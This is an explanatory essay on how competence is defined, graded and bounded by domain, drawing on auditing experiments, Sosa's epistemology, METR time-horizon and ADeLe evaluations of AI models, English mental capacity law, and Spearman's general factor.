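# Domain-specific and developmental competence in humans and machines

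## What it means to be competent in an area

Competence is the ability to get things right reliably, and it seldom covers every task in a job. Experienced auditors, for example, are good at judging accounts receivable (the money that customers owe a company), where they work with invoices, delivery records and payments made or missed, but they are much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Psychologists who study expertise call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some of a profession's tasks but not in others. Anyone who has to rely on a judgement from a person or an AI system needs some idea of the limits of the competence behind it.

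The auditors' weakness shows up in experiments. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) asked thirty-one audit professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, to review excerpts from earnings calls, in which chief executives answer analysts' questions about the quarter's results. Each auditor judged four companies from a pool of ten. Five of the ten had later restated the accounts under discussion, in connection with fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit, and the auditors knew that half the pool had done so. Using only their own judgement, they were right more than half the time about the honest companies but did no better than chance on the fraudulent ones.

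Audit partners have also done poorly at a less unusual task than listening for lies in a conference call. Hobson and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which researchers planted a fraud in written case materials, and fewer than half of the partners found it. Other work shows that experienced auditors are better than beginners at finding planted fraud, so they do have some skill, though it is weak. In practice, most fraud comes to light without auditors finding it. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases that examiners had investigated, tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common route. That figure is only loose evidence about auditors, since just 6 per cent of the cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that auditors have most reason to catch.

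### The basic terms

Competence is a lasting disposition to succeed reliably at a kind of task under stated conditions. A woman who speaks Portuguese keeps this competence while she is asleep, because she could still hold a conversation in it if someone woke her. Performance is what a person or system does on a given occasion or test, such as one conversation in Portuguese, including any mistakes. Observers cannot see competence directly, so they infer it from performance, and this inference can go wrong in many ways.

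Reliability is the share of judgements of a given kind, made in given conditions, that are correct. If a radiologist reads 200 chest X-rays in a quiet room and gets 188 right, her reliability at that work is 94 per cent. The figure depends on which cases are counted. An auditor who calls every company honest scores 50 per cent on a pool that is half fraudulent, like the one Hobson and colleagues used, but 98 per cent on a pool with two frauds in a hundred, though his ability has not changed. Choosing which class of cases to count is a hard problem in its own right.

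A domain is a class of tasks or questions in which someone claims or measures competence. Chess is a domain, and so is reading chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. The everyday name of an activity can cover two domains. Ernest Sosa, a philosopher at Rutgers University, gave the example of archery in an interview with Richard Marshall. A competition archer has to shoot when his turn comes, at the target in front of him. A hunter also has to decide which shots are worth taking. A champion in competition could therefore be a poor hunter if he kept shooting at deer that were too far away.

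Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, her confidence at that level is well calibrated. Calibration differs from reliability. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time, and says so, is well calibrated but too unreliable to be much help. A physician who is right nine times in ten but always claims to be certain is reliable but overconfident, so her patients will put too much trust in the diagnoses she gets wrong.

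### Seat, shape and situation

The definition of competence depends heavily on the phrase "under stated conditions", which Sosa has worked on for four decades. He holds that a person knows something when their belief is true because of their competence, so his account of knowledge requires an account of competence. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* recounts that as early as 1981 he tied the reliability of a way of forming beliefs to the subject's "normal state and surroundings". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* quotes his 2007 definition of a competence as a disposition, based in the agent, that would make success certain or highly likely in suitably normal conditions.

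Sosa later divided competence into three parts, which a review of his book *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains with his example of a driver. The seat is the innermost skill, which resides in the brain, nervous system and body. A driver keeps it even when asleep or drunk. The shape is the driver's present state of being awake, sober and alert. The situation is what surrounds the driver, such as the road surface and the light. The driver has what Sosa calls the complete competence to drive well only when all three are in place.

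Competence fails in a different way depending on which part is missing. A sober, well-rested person who has never driven crashes on a dry road at noon because she lacks the seat, which is the skill itself. A good driver crashes after a bottle of wine because she is in the wrong shape, although she still has her skill and will be able to use it again tomorrow. Another good driver, sober and awake, crashes on black ice in fog because the situation is wrong. The three crashes look the same to someone who sees only the result, but they call for different remedies. The beginner needs lessons, the drunk driver needs a night's sleep, and the driver on the ice needs someone to grit the road.

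This is why the question "Is she a competent driver?" can have two correct answers on the same evening. She may have the skill but be unfit to drive that evening, so a definite answer has to include the conditions.

According to Sosa, a community selects the conditions that count for competence, based on where it cares about good performance. Nobody tests drivers who have drunk a gallon of wine and are steering under water (the reviewer's example), because nobody has a use for driving well in that state. Competence is then partly a matter of convention, but only in the sense that convention determines which facts about performance we call competence. Whether a particular driver would succeed in particular conditions is still a fact about her and the road.

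The convention leaves some disputes unsettled. Sosa holds that the cyclist Lance Armstrong had a disposition to win while on performance-enhancing drugs, but that this disposition was not a competence. The reviewer doubts that enhancement alone can settle this, and thinks it may depend on how the person uses the drug. A calculator in a mathematics exam raises a milder version of the same problem. There is probably no deep answer in that case, and the examiner only needs to say whether candidates may use one.

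No list of the conditions for competence is complete. In Sosa's example, a basketball player must consider how tired he is and how far he is from the basket. He need not consider whether the lights are about to fail, although he will miss if they do. Sosa calls the working lights a background condition, which must hold but which the player can take for granted without being negligent. Every test of competence depends on background conditions that the tester has not listed and may not have noticed, and the result may no longer apply if one of them changes.

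The scheme does not require a mind that intends to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sosa's way of assessing performances applies to a heartbeat as well as to ballet. It also applies fairly well to AI systems. The seat corresponds to what a model retains from training, and the situation includes the wording of the request and the available documents and tools. Shape is harder to place because it covers states such as drunkenness, which models do not have, but a setting that cuts short a model's working time on a problem comes close.

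### When performance misleads

A poor performance is evidence of a missing skill only if the performer's shape and situation were in order, and often they were not. A child who can subtract fails a worksheet because the instructions confuse her, and a good translator makes beginner's mistakes at four in the morning. In these cases performance understates competence and the cause is easy to see, but it can also be nearly invisible, as it was with the auditors.

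Hobson and colleagues told some of their auditors that people who deceive often feel uncomfortable about it, and that this negative feeling is a cue to deception. These auditors were then right more than 50 per cent of the time on the fraudulent companies as well. Their accuracy on the honest companies also stayed above 50 per cent, which suggests that the hint did more than make them suspect fraud more often. They also became better at marking the particular sentences that had to do with the fraud. The hint was not enough by itself, since audit students who received it did no better than chance, as Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau. The experienced auditors seem to have had an ability that their judgements did not show without the hint, although thirty-one people is a small sample.

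Hobson and colleagues argue that the incentives of auditing had kept the ability hidden. Auditors who suspect a client face extra procedures, a broken budget and tense meetings, and an earlier experiment found that those who looked into fraud risks sceptically got worse evaluations. Finding a fraud brings few rewards. The researchers think auditors therefore learn, largely without noticing, to explain warning signs away. The theory is plausible, but their experiment tested whether the hint worked and provides much less evidence about why.

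Performance can overstate competence too. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa quotes Aristotle's remark that a person may produce something grammatical "by chance or under the supervision of another", neither of which shows a command of grammar. Chance is easier to deal with than supervision, because a longer test removes most of the luck. On a true-or-false test of ten questions, about one in six people who guess every answer will get seven or more right. On a test of a hundred questions, fewer than one guesser in ten thousand will get seventy or more.

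Making a test longer does not expose memorised answers. A student who has learned the answer key by heart will do well however long the test is, and so may an AI system whose training text contained the questions. This is a modern form of what Aristotle described as getting something right under another person's supervision, since the knowledge belongs to whoever wrote the key. Changing the numbers in a problem or rewording it exposes the memorisation.

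Sosa calls a performance "apt" only if it succeeds because of the performer's competence. Both the guesser and the memoriser seem to fail by that standard, though the memoriser is a slightly awkward case. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling observe in *Manifesting One’s Competences Successfully and Aptly* that whether a performance counts as apt depends heavily on how one describes it. The student with the answer key has performed aptly as a memoriser but not as an algebraist. A test score is therefore evidence of some competence, but the examiner still has to find out whether it is the one named in the test's title.

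### Three claims open to evidence

On this view, competence comes in degrees, is relative to a domain, and develops. Each of these claims could turn out to be false.

Competence comes in degrees of both reliability and breadth. One archer may hit the target more often than another, or be able to hit it from further away or in stronger wind. Sosa points out that an archer could make himself superbly reliable by shooting only at targets a foot away, and that this would be an unimpressive competence. There can be no simple way to rank two archers when one is steadier and the other has the wider range. It would count against the claim that competence comes in degrees if people generally either always succeeded at a kind of task or never did. A few abilities are like that, such as knowing the combination of a safe. If most were, an intermediate score would reflect only the mix of things a person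 can and cannot do, and talk of degrees would add nothing.

Sosa (1991) illustrates that competence is relative to a domain with an example that needs no special training. In good light, a person can tell at a glance that a white figure on a black background is a triangle. She cannot identify a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve faces, in the same light unless she is unusually gifted or stops to count. Her reliability differs even though her eyes and attention are the same. A single ability that determined performance in every field would refute the claim. Anyone who knew a person's level of that ability could predict her results in any field, after allowing for the difficulty of the tasks, without testing her in it. A mere tendency for people who are good at one thing to be good at others would not refute it, because such a tendency allows many exceptions.

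The claim that competence develops means that practice, teaching and experience change the skill itself. The claim would be undermined if skill levels were fixed and training improved only performance, for instance by making people familiar with the format of a test. The gap between the veteran auditors and the students is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, since people with a talent for the work may have stayed in the profession longer. Development also doesn't always mean improvement. According to Peecher, new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none, and after enough years of learning not to raise false alarms, they tend to overestimate innocence.

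## How competence is graded and how a domain is drawn

Competence comes in degrees, so comparing two AI systems, or matching one to a job, requires a scale. The best-known scale is the length of the tasks a system can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built it for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine-learning research, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take many hours. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times. The longer a task took people, the less often the systems completed it.

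The researchers describe this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the system completes the task, and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The system's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The slope, b, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

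Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope b of 0.6, roughly the average on these tasks according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so b times the number of doublings is 1.2, and p is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77 per cent. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer, which gives about 23 per cent. At an 80 per cent success rate, success is four times as likely as failure, so b times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The task must therefore be 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 12 minutes long. This gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons.

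The same system is competent at hour-long tasks for someone who needs it to succeed half the time, but not for someone who needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The required success rate depends on the losses from failure. If a success gains g and a failure loses c, relying on the system is worthwhile only when its probability of success, p, is greater than c/(c + g). This threshold is 50 per cent when the loss equals the gain, 80 per cent when the loss is four times the gain, and 98 per cent when it is 49 times the gain. According to the curve, this system succeeds 98 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 40 seconds or less.

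That last figure is unreliable. In a list of caveats that METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors writes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect system would succeed on only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

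Even the 80% figure depends on the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes an alternative in which a system's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The system in the example would then have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes instead of 12. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 per cent. The analyst also altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These better results lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks and could drop more steeply.

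Minutes are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The minutes also depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

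Task length is sometimes a poor predictor of success. METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67 per cent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A horizon calculated from such data would mean little. Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between fields, so the hour in the example describes one system on one kind of work.

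### Eighteen scales instead of one

Two tasks that each take an hour can require quite different abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate each test question on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method they call ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric describing what a question demands at each level, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or above, with three sample questions per level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to read and complete, since both can make a question harder without making its content more advanced. In one classic puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she did not see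 Anne move it. This puzzle may score 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for working with quantities.

The researchers wanted a given level to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can solve a level 2 question, and about one in a thousand a level 4 question. They based this partly on how many people reach each stage of education, and did not test it on a large sample of people. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) adapts the method to jobs but drops the assumption that a 4 on one scale equals a 4 on another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) instead tries to translate the levels into success rates for the world's population.

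GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. All five raters helped write the paper, so outsiders might read the rubrics differently.

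Once the questions were rated, Zhou and colleagues drew a characteristic curve for each AI model on each scale. For each scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, worked out how often the model succeeded at each level, and fitted a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model, answered 62 per cent of 3,785 natural science questions correctly, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its score would fall below 40 per cent but its ability would still be 4.3. Ability is an estimate of the competence behind the score, which measures performance on a particular mix of questions.

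The 18 abilities together make up the model's ability profile. In a simplified example from the paper, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the question demands level 4, and its high third ability doesn't make up for the gap.

A profile also explains some apparently contradictory findings. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another because the second is much more demanding.

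The researchers trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. The inputs were the question's 18 demand ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these statistical models with two predictors that worked from the wording of the question: a language model fine-tuned (given extra training) for the task, and a simpler method that turns words into numbers. The table shows how well each predictor separated successes from failures. A score of 0.84 means that, given one question the language model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gives the first a higher chance of success 84 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

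| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Words turned into numbers | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predict success better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar questions, but no better on familiar ones. They also take far fewer resources to use once the questions have been rated. The predicted probabilities are close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

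Prediction worsens most for the models people are most likely to trust with hard problems. For OpenAI's o1, which works through problems at length before answering, the figure drops from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that their questions leave parts of the range of demands uncovered and include too few very hard items. This is plausible, but only a better set of questions can confirm it. Microsoft reports that the method is about 88 per cent accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This closely matches the 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but that figure measures ranking, not the percentage of predictions that were right.

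The method has so far covered only text questions whose answers a program can mark. The strongest model in the study was o1, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. The scales were still at version 1.0 when the work appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). The researchers have proposed a further rubric to divide the top category into levels from 5 to 10, and in a 2026 blog post the ADeLe Team asked other researchers to help define newer versions. Romero, Li and colleagues have since released 28 rubrics for propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026).

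### Doing more of a task and doing it better

Measuring competence this way assumes that someone can be more or less competent at something. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something comes in degrees. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), thought that it plainly did. He argued that a boy can partly know how to do something, but either knows or doesn't know that Sussex is an English county. This was one of Ryle's reasons for distinguishing knowing how from knowing facts.

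Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected that conclusion in *Knowing How* (2001). In their view, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she grasps this fact practically. They distinguish this knowledge from the ability to act on it, arguing that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play, though she no longer can. But if knowledge of a fact is all or nothing, their theory seems to make knowing how all or nothing too, even though we often say that one person knows how to swim better than another.

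In *Know-How and Gradability* (2017), Carlotta Pavese defends the view that know-how is knowledge of facts by separating two things that comparisons of know-how can mean. A cook who can make the pastry but not the filling knows in part how to make a pie, because she has only part of the answer to how to make one. Two other cooks may both have a complete answer, but one knows a method that gives a crisper crust, so she knows how to make a pie better. A cook either knows a given fact or doesn't, but she can know more of the relevant facts than another cook, or know a better method.

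It is less clear how Pavese's account can handle a pianist whose trills become more even after a month of practice, though she can't name anything new she has learned. A defender might say that she now knows a more precise way of moving her fingers. But then any improvement could count as a new fact, which would make the theory very hard to refute. The defender could instead say that only her execution has improved, not her knowledge. In that case something other than knowledge comes in degrees, and it looks very much like competence. Either way, researchers can measure how often she plays the trill evenly without settling the dispute.

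Pavese's distinction matters for testing, though, because a pass mark hides differences in quality. Kwa and colleagues score every result as a pass or a fail, including results that began as a continuous score, and Zhou and colleagues use only questions that a model either gets right or doesn't. Two systems that pass equally often at every task length have the same time horizon, even if one writes excellent code and the other writes clumsy code that just passes, a difference that matters to someone who has to maintain the code for ten years.

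### The generality problem

A success rate is measured over a class of cases, and any single judgement falls into many classes. Suppose a family doctor examines a mole on the sole of a dark-skinned patient's foot and says it is harmless. Later tests have checked 1,000 of her earlier diagnoses, and 900 were right. Of the 1,000, 100 concerned skin complaints, and she got 80 of them right. Forty of the skin complaints were moles, and she got 34 right. Ten of the moles were on dark skin, and she got 6 right. She has never before judged a mole on the sole of a foot. On these invented figures, she is 90, 80, 85 or 60 per cent reliable, depending on the class, and this diagnosis falls into all four.

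Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this difficulty in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, a woman named Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produced her belief could be classed as seeing, as recognising a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as looking at something through glass. These types differ in reliability, so reliabilists cannot determine whether her belief is justified without specifying which type counts. Conee and Feldman argued that no reliabilist had found a principled way to choose.

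An AI system's average success rate on a class of tasks can also be badly wrong for most of the tasks in it. A GPT-5 agent (OpenAI's model, set up to carry out tasks by itself) has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert about that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

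One reply is to use the narrowest statistically uniform class, by dividing the cases until no further division changes the success rate. The doctor's results for moles on dark skin differ from her results for other moles, so moles in general are too broad a class. James Beebe developed a version of this idea in 2004. He first groups cases by the kind of problem and the mental procedure used to solve it, then looks for the broadest uniform class within the group. This approach has some appeal because it keeps a doctor's good results with sore throats from hiding her poor results with moles.

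Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued in 2013 that Beebe's rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. Some feature always separates the doctor's correct diagnoses from her mistakes, even if it is only the fact that they are correct. If any such feature may be used to divide the cases, each class ends up with a success rate of either 100 per cent or zero, and calling a diagnosis reliable just means that it is right. Even if we allow only features that the doctor can observe beforehand, someone must still decide which ones to include. Dividing the cases also leaves fewer in each class, which makes estimates of reliability less precise. Six correct diagnoses out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a true reliability anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

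Another reply is to choose the class according to the purpose of the assessment. Mark Heller argued in 1995 that the context in which we call someone reliable determines the type of process we have in mind. A clinic choosing someone to see patients with all kinds of complaints can reasonably use the doctor's figure of 90 per cent. If it wants her to run a service for moles, it should use the 85 per cent figure. The patient wants the figure for people like him, even though it rests on only ten cases.

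Conee and Feldman objected that an ordinary context often leaves several classes equally relevant. They also wanted a single fact about whether a belief is justified, whereas on Heller's account the answer can change with the person asking. This is a serious problem for a theory of justification, but a much smaller one for somebody deciding whom to trust, since the clinic and the patient have different decisions to make. The greater practical risk is that someone with a stake in the result will choose a class that makes the success rate look good. A company selling a diagnostic program would probably rather quote its success rate for all complaints than its rate for moles.

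The two replies work better together. The purpose can set the outer boundary of the class, and the assessor can then divide the cases inside it by any feature that seems to matter, as long as enough cases remain for a useful estimate. The demand levels of Zhou and colleagues are one way to divide them. Choosing the class before seeing the results makes it harder to pick one for its good score. This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, and two careful assessors could still stop dividing at different points.

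### How the law gets to yes or no

A doctor whose patient refuses treatment must decide whether to respect the refusal, so a percentage score for competence isn't enough. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, she must consider whether the patient can make that particular decision at that particular time. A person aged 16 or over lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes him unable to make the decision when it has to be made. He is unable to make it if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate his choice. The Act presumes capacity, and anyone who claims that a person lacks it must show that this is more likely than not.

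A case from 1994, before the Act, shows why capacity is assessed for a particular decision. A patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had been a great doctor. He developed gangrene in his foot, and refused an amputation even though a surgeon thought he had about a 15 per cent chance of surviving without it. The judge found that he understood what the doctors had told him about his leg and could make the choice, regardless of his beliefs about his career. He survived with his leg, but the finding that he had capacity did not depend on that outcome.

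The generality problem arises here too, because someone has to define the decision, and the definition can affect whether a person counts as competent. In *A Local Authority v JB*, a judge asked whether a man with autism and impaired cognition had the capacity to consent to sexual relations, and found that he did. The Court of Appeal said the proper question was whether he could decide to engage in sexual relations, which requires understanding that the other person must also consent. There was evidence that he did not understand this, so the court set aside the finding. The Supreme Court agreed in 2021.

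For children under 16, the leading case is *Gillick*, which the House of Lords decided in 1985. Victoria Gillick challenged government advice that a doctor could sometimes prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. She lost by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide ends when a child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what is proposed. Doctors call such a child Gillick competent. They judge competence separately for each decision, so a 13-year-old may be competent to agree to stitches for a cut but not to heart surgery.

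The courts have been less willing to judge competence moment by moment in children than in adults, whose capacity might change within a day if their illness fluctuates. In 1991 the Court of Appeal heard the case of a 15-year-old girl whose mental illness came and went, and who refused medication during a lucid period. It held that a child in her condition does not become Gillick competent simply by being well on a given day.

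Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the level of understanding required for competence should rise with the harm the patient risks by her choice. Suppose a woman with appendicitis is confused but has some grasp of her situation. She needs only a modest level of understanding to agree to a routine operation, since it is probably in her interests. She needs to understand much more to refuse it, because refusing could kill her. Buchanan and Brock accepted the odd-looking consequence that she can be competent to consent to the operation but not to refuse it.

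Critics thought this confused two questions. Mark Wicclair argued in 1991 that a risky decision demands more ability only if it is harder to understand, and that some very dangerous choices are simple. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert made a related objection in 1990. They thought a patient who understands her situation well enough to accept an operation also understands it well enough to refuse. In their view, doctors who want to overrule a seriously irrational refusal should say so and defend it, without calling the patient incompetent.

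Buchanan and Brock are right that we demand greater reliability when mistakes do more harm, as the rule c/(c + g) requires, and nobody thinks this unfair to surgeons or software. But the person who applies that rule to a machine bears the consequences or answers to those who do, and can usually find out whether the machine was right. A patient is deciding about her own life, and how bad an outcome would be depends partly on what she values. If her doctor judges the outcome by his own values and then raises the threshold because he dislikes her answer, the test no longer measures her competence. It would be safer to keep the threshold fixed and look harder for evidence when a mistake could be fatal.

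English law has moved partly towards the critics' position. In 1992 Lord Donaldson said in the Court of Appeal that a more serious decision requires greater capacity, which is close to Buchanan and Brock's view. The 2005 Act has no such sliding scale. It does count the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a choice as part of the information a person must understand, so a choice with grave consequences can require her to understand more. It also forbids treating a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.

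## Why high overall ability leaves room for weak areas

Someone far above average overall can still be below average at something. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but the tendency is loose. English courts judge a person's capacity one decision at a time, while employers and buyers of AI systems more often go by an overall score, and this tendency gives them some reason to do so.

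### The general factor in people

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, described the pattern in 1904. He compared children's results in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and a test of telling musical pitches apart. Every pair of results had a positive correlation, from 0.83 for Classics and French down to 0.40 for pitch and music. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise and fall together.) Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many other sets of tests, and they call it the positive manifold.

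Spearman's explanation was a general factor, a single dimension on which people differ and which affects their score on every test to some extent. A test's correlation with the factor is its loading. If two tests share only the factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. An analyst therefore extracts the factor by finding the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. For Spearman's data, this gives loadings of 0.958 for Classics, 0.882 for French, 0.673 for pitch and 0.646 for music. The product is 0.84 for Classics and French and 0.43 for pitch and music, both close to the correlations he observed.

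The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (how widely people's scores spread) that the factor explains. The average share across Spearman's six measures is 63 per cent, which is high. Analysts today often use the first principal component instead, which is the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variance. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as verbal or spatial ones, from skills that only one test requires, and from measurement error.

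A factor summarises correlations, and psychologists disagree about what produces them. Spearman suspected a kind of mental energy. His successors have proposed faster information processing, a better working memory or a larger brain. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues grant that these play a major role in intelligence, but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause.

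Edward Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson argued that scores on different tests can correlate without a single cause, because the tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes, and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though this mind has no general ability.

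Van der Maas and colleagues recount three objections to this theory, from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they ought to use few processes. Second, repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating one backwards, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes one specific impairment, whereas the theory predicts a general decline.

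Their own theory, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the help from all the other abilities. If a child has two abilities with limits of 10 and 6, and each helps the other with a weight of 0.3, the abilities end up at about 13.0 and 9.9. If the limits vary independently and equally from child to child, the final levels still correlate at 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. A general factor therefore appears in the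 scores although the model contains none. It still appears when there is some competition between abilities, as when a chess player has no time to become expert in anything else.

Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at finding the missing piece of a pattern, and those who began as better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than either a single general factor or the theory that people invest their reasoning ability in acquiring knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children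 aged six to eight. But neither study tested whether training one ability improves the other, and vocabulary and reasoning are only two of the many abilities that correlate.

Whichever theory is right, a test score also depends on factors specific to that test, so a very able person can have weak areas. How many she has depends heavily on the tests' loadings on the general factor.

### How many weak areas to expect

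A simple version of Spearman's model gives some idea of the numbers. It treats a person's ability in a domain as a mixture of a general level and a part specific to that domain:

domain ability = L × general level + √(1 − L²) × specific part

L is the loading. The general level and the specific parts are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square root keeps domain ability on the same scale. Two domains with loading L correlate at L².

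If a woman's general level is 3 standard deviations above average, which only about one person in 740 exceeds, and the loading is 0.5, her expected ability in any domain is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Her actual abilities vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √0.75, or 0.87. She is below average in a domain if her specific part is more than 1.5/0.87 = 1.73 standard deviations below average, which has a probability of about 4.2 per cent. Across 50 domains, she can expect to be below average in about two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.958⁵⁰, or about 88 per cent.

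| Loading (L) | Correlation between domains | Chance that a given domain is below average | Expected number out of 50 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 2.1 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.2% | 0.6 | 46% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.16% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.003% | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Weak areas almost disappear at a loading of 0.8, but mental tests have an average loading of about 0.6. Plumbing and tax law probably have lower loadings, since skill in them depends heavily on whether a person has learned them.

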